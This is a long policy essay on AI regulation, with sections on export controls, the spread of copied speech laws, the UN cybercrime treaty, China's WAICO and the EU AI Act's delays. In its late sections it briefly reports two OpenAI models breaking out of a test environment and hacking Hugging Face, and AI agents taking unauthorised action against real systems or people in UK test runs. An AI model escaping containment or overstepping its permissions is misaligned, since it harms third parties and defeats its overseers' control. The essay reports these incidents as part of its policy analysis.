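Rules on everyday uses of AI may do more damage than rules on frontier models. Colorado's 2024 act, as passed, required organisations that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to assess it yearly for discrimination and offer people an appeal. Alexander thinks that such duties could scare hospitals, schools and small businesses away from AI, and that China hopes to win through this kind of practical use. The costs are hard to estimate. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted that the EU's AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 percent. The researchers whose cost figures it used objected that the figures applied only to high-risk systems, and in full only to companies without existing quality controls.

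Safety rules might help a country stay ahead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and Alexander argues that stealing models is one way China could catch up. Strange Loop Canon replies that companies already guard assets worth billions, and that theft doesn't seem to explain China's progress so far. Requiring disclosure probably does little to help or hurt a country's lead.

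### Evidence from privacy law

Researchers have studied the economic effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, more closely than those of any other technology law.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. The researchers used a model of how people choose apps and why developers make them to estimate that users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. Because the store is global, there was no similar store outside the law's reach to compare it with. The study therefore relies heavily on timing, and other changes in 2018 could explain part of the fall. It also does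 not count the value of better privacy.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman used American technology companies as a comparison group to measure how venture investment in European ones changed after the law took effect. They reported in a 2018 working paper that, relative to America, the number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. The data ended about four months after the law took effect, so some investors may only have been waiting to see how officials would enforce it. Because the results are relative, an investment boom in America would also appear as a decline in Europe.

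Two further studies measure effects closer to AI. Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a cloud provider and found that two years after the law, European companies stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less processing than comparable American ones. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that within a week of the law taking effect, websites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent for European visitors, and were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google and Facebook. Most of this change had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

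These studies make it hard to argue that technology regulation does no economic harm. But the GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including an app developer working alone, and it restricts the data that many of their businesses depend on. A frontier safety law covers a few companies that raise billions and mainly requires them to test and disclose. The results therefore apply fairly well to laws like Colorado's but poorly to frontier safety laws like California's. One finding, that small suppliers suffered the most, probably applies to both kinds of law.

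European experience also supports the distinction between delaying a product's release and slowing its development. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU in April 2025, about five months after it did so in the United States, and blamed the EU's competition law for the delay. Apple's engineers in California could keep working in the meantime.

### China's crackdown on its technology companies

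China regulated its own companies much more harshly. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before about $34 billion of its shares were due to start trading. Over the next two years officials fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, removed the ride-hailing app Didi from app stores, banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and stopped approving new video games for about eight months. Alibaba's share price fell by about 80 percent between October 2020 and October 2022.

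Ke Rong, Daniel Sokol, Di Zhou and Feng Zhu found that the 2021 competition guidelines for online platforms, which were part of the campaign, discouraged entrepreneurship. Entrepreneurs founded 51,302 start-ups in China in 2018 and only 1,202 in 2023, according to data from IT Juzi, a data company, published in the Financial Times. But the fall began before the crackdown and coincided with Covid lockdowns, a property slump and a retreat by American investors. Counts of recent start-ups also tend to miss companies that have not yet raised money.

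Yet China's frontier AI companies emerged during or just after the campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023, and within three years both had models less than a year behind the American frontier. One explanation is that officials were attacking consumer internet companies while encouraging chips and AI, so money and engineers moved to the favoured fields. Even if that is right, the AI companies might have done better still without the damage to investors' confidence.

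For American policy, the episode is better evidence about arbitrary power than about regulation in general. Investors could not have prepared for a rule that officials announced two days before a listing, but they can plan for the cost of a published test. If the American government took models off the market by letter, it would be copying the part of China's approach that did the most harm.

### China's own rules for AI

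The claim that regulation helps a country's rivals depends on the rivals' companies not bearing a similar burden. China's approval process for public chatbots is more burdensome than anything in American law. Baidu presented Ernie Bot, its competitor to ChatGPT, in March 2023, but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, after new rules had taken effect and officials had approved it. That wait of five and a half months was far longer than the White House's 30 days.

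China's own AI rules weaken the claim that regulation in the United States would help China, though less than they first seem to. They cover only services for the mainland public, so they mostly delay domestic releases and don't restrict research. Engineers also spend time maintaining the required tests and keyword lists, but nobody outside the companies knows how much this slows them down. China's rules therefore roughly offset the effect of an American review before release, but they would not offset an American halt.

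### Chip export controls

The American rules with the greatest effect on the AI race are probably those designed to slow China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. People who argue that regulation helps rival states seldom describe these controls as AI regulation, but they require licences, impose costs on American companies and give officials wide discretion.

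Alexander's essay compares the effect of chip export controls with that of safety rules, using forecasts from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Nvidia could sell its advanced chips to China freely. Both drops are much larger than the fall from 10 to 9.8 that Alexander attributes to safety laws.

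Anthropic also supports export controls on chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within America's control. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits the controls with a major part of the American lead. He also argues for mandatory testing there, but concedes that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, an Anthropic policy paper cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also gains commercially from the controls.

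Recent evidence suggests that American chip export controls can slow Chinese AI developers. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 imposes licence requirements aimed at Chinese companies' use of large numbers of American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had planned to finish a model with about 3 trillion parameters by the end of the year, and the rule could push the launch into 2027. A six-month delay for one Chinese company is about eight times as long as the delay from a 2 percent drag on American research over three years.

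Z.AI was also delayed because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models. Distillation gives a company some of the benefit of chips it cannot buy, so export controls work less well where developers don't protect their models.

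Opponents of the export controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry and deprive American companies of customers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter of 2025 after the US government restricted a chip it had designed for China. Sacks and Huang have argued that selling chips to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. According to DW, the chip shortage led Chinese companies to concentrate on open models built with "good enough" technology, which in the opponents' view made them more efficient competitors.

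Alexander replies that China wants its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips, and that researchers everywhere already look for efficiency. If scarcity made developers stronger, very strict safety rules would strengthen American developers, and no critic of regulation believes that. This is a good answer to the argument from efficiency, but it doesn't settle whether lost sales speed up Chinese chipmaking, which may take a decade to become clear.

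The gap between American and Chinese models averaged seven months under the export controls, but this cannot settle the dispute because nobody knows whether the gap would have been two months without them or much the same. Compute is a more direct measure, and the American advantage in compute is large. People who oppose a transparency rule because of China but support selling China advanced chips are worrying about losing days of the American lead while supporting a policy that could give up years of it. Strange Loop Canon criticizes Alexander's conclusion but agrees that some opponents of safety rules argue in bad faith on this point.

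### Chinese open-weight models

The rivalry claim is also about whose models other people use. Open-weight models matter most because they are free to download and Chinese companies publish many of the best. In 2025 researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese models made up 17.1 percent of downloads over the year to August and American ones 15.8 percent, the first time China had led. Another study that year, by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, measured use rather than downloads. It found that Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2 percent of OpenRouter's weekly traffic in late 2024 to almost 30 percent in some weeks, and averaged about 13 percent.

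Neither figure measures share of the whole market. One person may download a model a thousand times for automated tests. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch models, while most people use chatbots through the companies' own apps. Both studies also predate Kimi K3.

No American law restricted the publication of open-weight models while China's share was rising. Commercial decisions explain the rise better than regulation does. Meta had led the field with its Llama models, but the April 2025 version disappointed developers, and the company then turned to closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access, so they have little reason to give their best models away, while Chinese companies could win users abroad by doing so. The Chinese models were also good value. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on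 five of seven tests, by as much as 53 percent.

Future restrictions could still raise the Chinese share. A hospital in Brazil, for example, might have to keep patient records on its own computers, so it could not use a closed model over the internet. If American law stopped companies from publishing models above some level of ability, the hospital would have to choose between an older American model and a newer Chinese one. The American model might be only slightly worse, since Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were only four months behind closed ones on average in 2026. But most users like this hospital would probably take the better model. A ban would also do little for safety if anyone could download an equally capable Chinese model for free. This is one of the more convincing forms of the claim that regulation helps rivals, but it is an argument against bans and licensing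 and hardly applies to a duty to publish test results.

Restrictions on closed models can have the same effect. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based, and those customers had to go elsewhere. The export controls of June 2026 made Fable unavailable to everyone for 18 days. A foreign business that lost access has a reason to keep a copy of an open model on its own servers, since no government can withdraw it.

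The benefit to the Chinese state from such downloads is less clear. The developer earns nothing directly, and Beijing cannot switch the copies off. Beijing does gain some influence over what foreigners read, because the copies keep the censorship they were trained with, though a skilled user can remove much of it.

### What a lead is worth

Even a rule that slowed a country down by several months would strengthen an authoritarian rival only if the delay changed who holds power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. If he is right, the stakes are very high, but three years is more than four times the largest current estimate of the gap.

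Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity as a precedent. Thomas Edison's success with it made him rich but didn't give America a lasting advantage, and every developed country now has electricity. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how a slight advantage in models would become military dominance when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. China is strong in several of these. Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, doubts that China would try to topple the United States.

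The best argument that months matter is that AI may soon speed up its own development. If a model can do in a month what human researchers do in a year, an eight-month lead becomes a lead of eight years' work. A reader of Strange Loop Canon's essay objected that the rival would reach the same point eight months later and might then improve faster, unless the leader used the time to block the rival, for instance by buying up the world's chips. Anyone who expects such a speed-up has good reason to care about a three-week delay for testing, but they have at least as much reason to care whether the winning country can control what it has built, which may depend on those tests.

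## How laws are copied abroad and who shapes international rules

An AI safety law could help an authoritarian government even if it slowed no one's AI development. Foreign officials can copy the law, leave out the court oversight that limits it at home, and answer critics by pointing to the democracy that wrote it. They can also join the international bodies that write AI rules and steer those rules. Both have happened with internet rules, which are older than AI rules.

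### Germany's law on online speech

In 2017 Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) after failing to persuade Facebook to remove illegal hate speech more reliably. Social networks with over two million registered users had to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days, or risk fines of up to €50 million. The law created no new speech offences. Its direct effect in Germany seems to have been modest. YouTube removed fewer than a quarter of the 304,425 items that users reported in the first half of 2019.

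*The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019) counted 13 countries, besides the EU itself, that had since adopted or proposed broadly similar rules. Freedom House rated five of them "not free" (Belarus, Honduras, Russia, Venezuela and Vietnam), five "partly free" and three "free". A sequel (Mchangama and Alkiviadou, 2020) raised the total to 25.

Countries that copied the law generally still made someone other than a post's author responsible for removing it, but they changed which posts had to be removed.

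| Law | What had to come down | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2017 | Posts that broke listed sections of the criminal code | 24 hours if obvious, usually seven days if not |
| Venezuela, 2017 | Incitement to hatred, including on political grounds | Six hours after publication |
| Malaysia, 2018 | News that was "wholly or partly false" | Immediately |
| Russia, 2019 | "Unreliable information" and "blatant disrespect" for the state | When the official censor orders it |

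The countries that copied Germany's NetzDG also left out the protections around it. Germany has independent courts that enforce a constitutional right to free expression, while in Russia and Vietnam officials can order removals that no independent body reviews. A Malaysian court convicted a man under the country's anti-fake news law for a video in which he said that police took 50 minutes to respond to a shooting, while the police said they took eight. Malaysia's communications minister had defended the law by citing Germany's "own anti-fake news law". NetzDG does not cover fake news, so his defence relied more on Germany's reputation than on the content of its law.

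### Would those governments have censored anyway?

The figure of 25 countries overstates Germany's influence. Of the 11 countries in the second report, only four had referred to NetzDG, and five had no direct link to it beyond a similar theme. Kenya's rules took effect in July 2017, before the German law did, and Cambodia had begun work on its bill in 2010.

A stricter count would include only countries that passed a law after their officials cited the German one. There were seven by September 2020, going by the details in the two reports. France's constitutional court had struck down much of its law, and Malaysia had repealed its law after a change of government. The other five were Belarus, Russia, Singapore, Turkey and Venezuela. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that hostility to free speech in four of the five long predates NetzDG, and Belarus was already suppressing dissent systematically.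 Mchangama and Fiss concede that several of the countries they counted could have tightened their laws regardless.

So the causal claim is weakest in the countries where the laws did the most harm. It is more plausible where a government has to win over a parliament, a court or foreign donors, because a respectable precedent helps persuade them. Kyrgyzstan's government cited Germany, France and Britain as precedents for a bill on the "manipulation of information". Parliament approved it in June 2020, but the president sent it back for a review of its effect on human rights.

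Germany's NetzDG may also have shown other governments the usefulness of holding platforms responsible for users' posts. Vietnam had long punished bloggers, some with prison terms of up to 20 years, and its 2018 law added penalties for platforms. A senior official later said that a figure for takedown requests, presumably the share that platforms obeyed, had risen from 20–30 percent to 80–90 percent in some areas. But Vietnam never cited NetzDG, and China had already been holding platforms responsible in this way for years.

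Germany repealed most of NetzDG in 2024, when the EU's Digital Services Act replaced it. The repeal did not affect the laws other countries had modeled on NetzDG, so a government that regrets setting an example cannot easily undo its influence by repealing its own law.

### Have countries copied AI laws?

Some countries have copied from the EU's AI law. Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025 whose banned uses, such as manipulation and social scoring, closely resemble the EU's. Vietnam passed an AI law the following month that sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does, and bans manipulating people and exploiting vulnerable groups. Freedom House rates both countries "not free". South Korea and Brazil, both democracies, have also drawn on the EU's approach.

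Vietnam's legislators made an addition similar to those other countries made to the German model. Their law forbids AI-generated fakes that could seriously endanger national security or public order, and Vietnamese officials have stretched such phrases to cover ordinary criticism. The law also exempts AI used only for defence and security. The EU's Act has a similar exemption, but such an exemption matters much less where courts and newspapers can investigate the police.

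The EU's example probably didn't make either government more repressive, since both already had laws they could use against critics. Copying might even do a little good if a Kazakh lawyer could quote the ban on social scoring in court. The effect depends heavily on which parts of a law a government copies. California's SB 53 would let a censor read companies' safety plans and fine companies for lying in them. If the government instead copied the EU's rules on systemic risk, the censor could withdraw a chatbot for its effects on "the society as a whole", without the EU's courts to review the decision.

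Direct copies of China's chatbot rules are hard to find. Many countries now require labels on AI-generated content, as China does, but they could have adopted them independently. The clearest evidence of China trying to export a content rule for AI is a proposal it sent to the United Nations in August 2026. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China wants states to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. The proposal could also make advertising, payment and technical support companies liable if they should have known that a customer was using their services for crime.

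### The UN cybercrime convention

China's proposal would extend the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which began as a Russian project. Democracies already had a treaty on computer crime, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which 82 countries have joined. Russia helped to prepare that treaty but refused to sign it, and in 2017 sent the UN its own draft. The General Assembly voted 79 to 60 in December 2019 to start negotiations, and adopted the UN convention five years later.

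The convention requires each member to be able to intercept internet traffic and to share electronic evidence with other members. The duty to share evidence covers any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not it involves a computer. If a country punishes insults to its president with five years in prison, its police could ask another member for the emails of an exile who had mocked him. The other country may refuse if it thinks the purpose is political persecution, but a friendly government could comply.

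This is one of the main objections in Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), which 19 organisations signed. The organisations also object that the treaty has weak protections for journalists and security researchers and no way to suspend a member that systematically abuses human rights, and they urge governments not to sign it. Vietnam hosted the signing ceremony in October 2025 during a crackdown on dissent. It was later among the first three countries to ratify the treaty, according to VOV World's *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification of Cybercrime Convention with UN*.

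Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the Budapest Convention's committee, argued in Just Security that Russia got a treaty but not the one it wanted. Russia had asked for offences such as "extremism" and incitement to subversion. Instead, a coalition of democracies copied most of the core provisions from the Budapest Convention and added human rights safeguards, which Iran tried to remove with Russia's support. Seger has a professional attachment to the older treaty, but Russia's behaviour supports his reading. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reported in August 2026 that Moscow would ratify the new treaty only with reservations.

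Ninety-six countries had signed the UN Cybercrime Convention by early December 2026, but only three of the necessary 40 had ratified it, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The treaty therefore does not bind any country yet. The United States has not signed.

Governments may add to the UN Cybercrime Convention before it takes effect, because the 2024 resolution that adopted it also called for negotiations on a protocol with further crimes. Russia's draft lists extremism, public disorder, offences involving "historical content" and the criminal use of AI. It also covers any other intentional unlawful act that uses computer systems and causes substantial harm. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, and the United States called a protocol premature, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol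 talks reveal competing visions*. Governments will take up the question in January 2027, but they have not yet agreed how far outside groups may take part or whether those groups may criticise particular countries. If Russia and China prevailed, officials in many countries could cite a UN treaty when prosecuting someone for an AI-generated joke.

### Standards for facial recognition

Companies can influence international rules without a treaty by proposing technical standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, sets such standards for communications equipment. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, and few human rights specialists attend the technical meetings.

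A standard of this kind might describe what a city's camera network should be able to do, such as compare the faces of passers-by with a police database. When a ministry puts the standard in its purchasing rules, a company that already sells such a network gains an advantage. The surveillance features also become part of a normal specification, so nobody has to decide separately whether the city needs them.

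ITU standards are voluntary, however, and governments bought Chinese cameras for years without them. A standard has more effect once a country starts to regulate, because under world trade rules, governments are generally expected to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist. A country planning detailed AI rules therefore has a reason to care who attends ITU meetings. Influence at the ITU can also change. A Chinese official led the agency from 2015 to 2022, but that year its members elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, by 139 votes to 25 over a Russian candidate.

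### The UN's panel and China's organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which publishes an annual summary of research on AI's risks and benefits. No more than two of the experts may share a nationality. The other is a yearly dialogue among governments, companies and researchers, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel may not tell governments what to do and the dialogue cannot bind them, so neither gives an authoritarian government any direct power. Their influence would come through later laws that borrow their vocabulary. Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* warns that the push for state control over the internet has also appeared in the UN's early work on AI.

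China has meanwhile built the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, warning of an AI "monopoly" (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, including Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil and Serbia (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania were among those that signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, when the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*).

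So far WAICO mostly offers help. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that WAICO opened without having settled its leadership or how it would govern itself. Officials who learn to regulate AI in Shanghai may well adopt Chinese ideas about what chatbots should not say, but this is a guess, because WAICO is too new for anyone to have tested it.

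### Joining or staying away

The United States has refused to support global rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against it. The US reasoning partly resembles Peter Thiel's fear of world government, but it also reflects concern about China. Trump's AI Action Plan says Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition.

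Supporters of participation reply that staying away leaves the drafting to others. The cybercrime treaty is fairly good evidence for this. Lawfare attributes the 2019 vote partly to Russia's persistence and partly to a perceived lack of a legitimate Western alternative. Once the talks began, democracies that had opposed them took part anyway and replaced most of Russia's text with their own. If they had boycotted the talks, the treaty might have covered "extremism".

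Participation also has a drawback, because a treaty that Britain and Canada have signed looks more respectable than one that only Russia's friends support. The 19 organisations that oppose the convention would presumably have preferred no treaty to an improved one. But a country can negotiate and then decline to sign, as the United States has done so far. It then has some influence over the text without endorsing the result.

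The AI Action Plan recommended that American diplomats counter authoritarian influence from inside international bodies. The administration has not consistently followed this recommendation. In January 2026 it announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations, including the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online.

If the United States stays out of WAICO, American companies are not exempt from foreign rules either. WAICO cannot bind an American developer directly, but if Brazil and Indonesia adopted its recommendations as law, the developer would have to follow them in both countries, which together have nearly half a billion people.

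None of these bodies depended on American AI regulation. Russia began proposing treaties on "information security" in 1998, and China launched WAICO while the United States had no federal law on frontier models. A country that declines to regulate AI at home will still have to deal with these bodies. The exception would be a treaty to cap AI training, which would create a powerful new body. MIRI's draft of such a treaty would give China a veto.

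### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed an alternative to both the UN and staying away. In the June 2026 essay in which he called for mandatory testing, he argued that democracies should form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against AI-enabled attacks and share the economic benefits. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join later if they met the standards, and ideally every country would eventually belong.

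The plan answers part of the concern about who writes the rules, because Russia and China would not help write them. It also gives members a benefit they could lose, which the UN does not. The 19 organisations complained that the cybercrime convention cannot suspend an abusive government, whereas a coalition that controlled the best chips could stop supplying them to one. Members would keep full authority over their own affairs, so the plan is far from the world government that Bryan Caplan and Thiel fear. Still, leaving would be hard for a country whose hospitals and army ran on the coalition's chips.

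Deciding which countries meet the standard would be difficult. Amodei names no body to judge whether a member had begun to use AI against its own citizens. The leading member would probably be the United States, which controls much of the supply. But his essay calls for the United States to ban fully autonomous weapons at home and to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk, so by those terms it would not yet qualify. Members would also have commercial and military reasons to admit useful partners. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of advanced chips to state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, neither of which is a democracy.

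The Budapest Convention on cybercrime gives some idea of how international AI rules might spread. A group made up mostly of democracies wrote it and let others join, and it grew to 82 members, including Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines. Russia still launched a competing treaty, but most of that treaty's text came from the Convention, and interest in joining the Convention rose during the UN talks on the Russian proposal. But membership did not make governments liberal. Turkey had belonged for more than five years when it passed its own version of Germany's speech law.

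## How AI rules have tightened and loosened in different countries

The harm a bad AI law can do depends partly on how long it lasts. Many critics of regulation expect officials to keep any power a law gives them and then ask for more. If they are right, legislators should be wary of even a mild law, because a harsher one will probably follow. By the end of 2026, enough governments had passed, postponed or repealed AI rules to allow a first test of this prediction.

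### Higgs's ratchet

The best-known version of the prediction is in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs. He argued that the US federal government grew in the 20th century mainly because of the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. In Econlib's summary of his argument, the government gave up much of its added power after each crisis, but never all of it, a pattern Higgs called a "ratchet effect".

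Government powers that outlast a crisis matter because officials can use them in the next one. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control wartime commerce. In March 1933, with the country at peace, Franklin Roosevelt cited it to close every bank in the United States. Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* attributes this lasting growth of government power to opportunists inside and outside government, who pursue their own aims at each stage of an emergency.

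The effect is hard to measure. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that US federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024. But the population more than doubled, so federal employees per 1,000 people fell from about 13 to 9. This does not refute Higgs, who thought that a government's size is a poor guide to its "coercive power", according to *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past*, a review of his book. For AI, what officials can make a company do is therefore a better measure than the number of laws.

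Applied to AI, the thesis predicts that governments will sharply expand their powers after a frightening event and later give up only some of the new ones. A repeal is consistent with the thesis if some of the new power survives, but a full return to the earlier level would count against it. Postponing a rule that has never applied is weak evidence either way, because officials give up no power they were using.

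### Seven governments compared

The number of AI laws has grown. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) cites a Stanford count of 148 AI-related bills that 32 countries enacted between 2016 and 2023. But such counts include both laws that bind companies and laws that fund research. In late 2025, Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2025) found comprehensive AI legislation in only three of 14 jurisdictions.

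*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers individual provisions in jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, as of July 2026. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required a developer to have its model evaluated.

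| | What it enacted | Whom it binds | What officials gained | What happened next | Freedom House rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, 2024 | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | Documents, access to models, recalls, fines | Legislators delayed some rules and added others in 2026 | Free in most members |
| UK | No general AI law | Nobody | No new powers over developers | The government had promised a law on the most powerful models | Free |
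| South Korea | Basic Act, in force January 2026 | AI companies, including foreign ones | Inspections, corrective orders, small fines | The ministry suspended fines for at least a year | Free |
| Japan | Promotion act, 2025 | Companies, but without penalties | Investigations and advice | Still relied on guidance in August 2026 | Free |
| Vietnam | AI law, in force March 2026 | Developers, suppliers and users | Suspension or recall after serious incidents | Older systems have until 2027 to comply | Not free |
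| Kazakhstan | AI law, in force January 2026 | Owners and users of AI systems | Enforcement of bans and labelling | Too new to judge | Not free |
| US, federal | Biden's order, 2023 | Developers of the largest models | Reports of safety tests | Trump revoked it in 2025 and began model reviews in 2026 | Free |

China's content rules tightened steadily after 2023, but they extended a censorship system that was already decades old. Otherwise they would fit the prediction better than any row in the table.

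### The EU delays some rules and enforces others

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on practices such as social scoring began in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began that August. Rules on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or assessing loans, were due to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these rules in a package called the digital omnibus (Euronews, 2025).

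The European Commission attributed the delay to Europe's standards bodies, which had missed an August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. There was also political pressure to cut rules. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that several groups, from liberals to the far right, thought the cuts too small. The Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail".

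Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the final text to 24 July 2026. High-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's member governments, the omnibus also exempts machinery from direct application of the Act.

The omnibus tightened the Act in other places. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The omnibus also put the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, in charge of applications whose developer also built the underlying model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. National authorities still supervise some areas,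 such as policing and banking.

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models started on schedule. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can now be fined just for refusing a request for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so.

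Pressure on the Office to act had grown after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter that urged the EU to escalate if necessary, up to removing models from the market.

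The omnibus gave relief mostly to the many businesses that use AI for decisions about people, while officials gained power over the few companies that build the most capable models. For someone who fears political pressure on AI companies, this is less reassuring than the reverse would be. A shortage of staff still limits EU enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and by March only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their contact point for enforcement.

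### Britain, South Korea and Japan

Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. Two years later, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) still described the country as relying on its existing regulators, each covering its own field, such as medicines or finance. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people 19 times across ten of its test runs. If Higgs's thesis is right, an event like this should lead to new powers.

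Australia backed away from mandatory AI rules. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and considered a general AI act. In December 2025 it chose a National AI Plan instead, according to the University of Zurich.

South Korea is one of the few countries with a comprehensive AI law (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide*). Its parliament passed the Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The science ministry can inspect a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. A large developer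 could afford to challenge almost any order in court, although it might still worry about its reputation.

The ministry decided not to impose fines for at least the first year. Unlike a repeal, this decision leaves the power to fine in the statute, so the ministry can begin using it without asking parliament.

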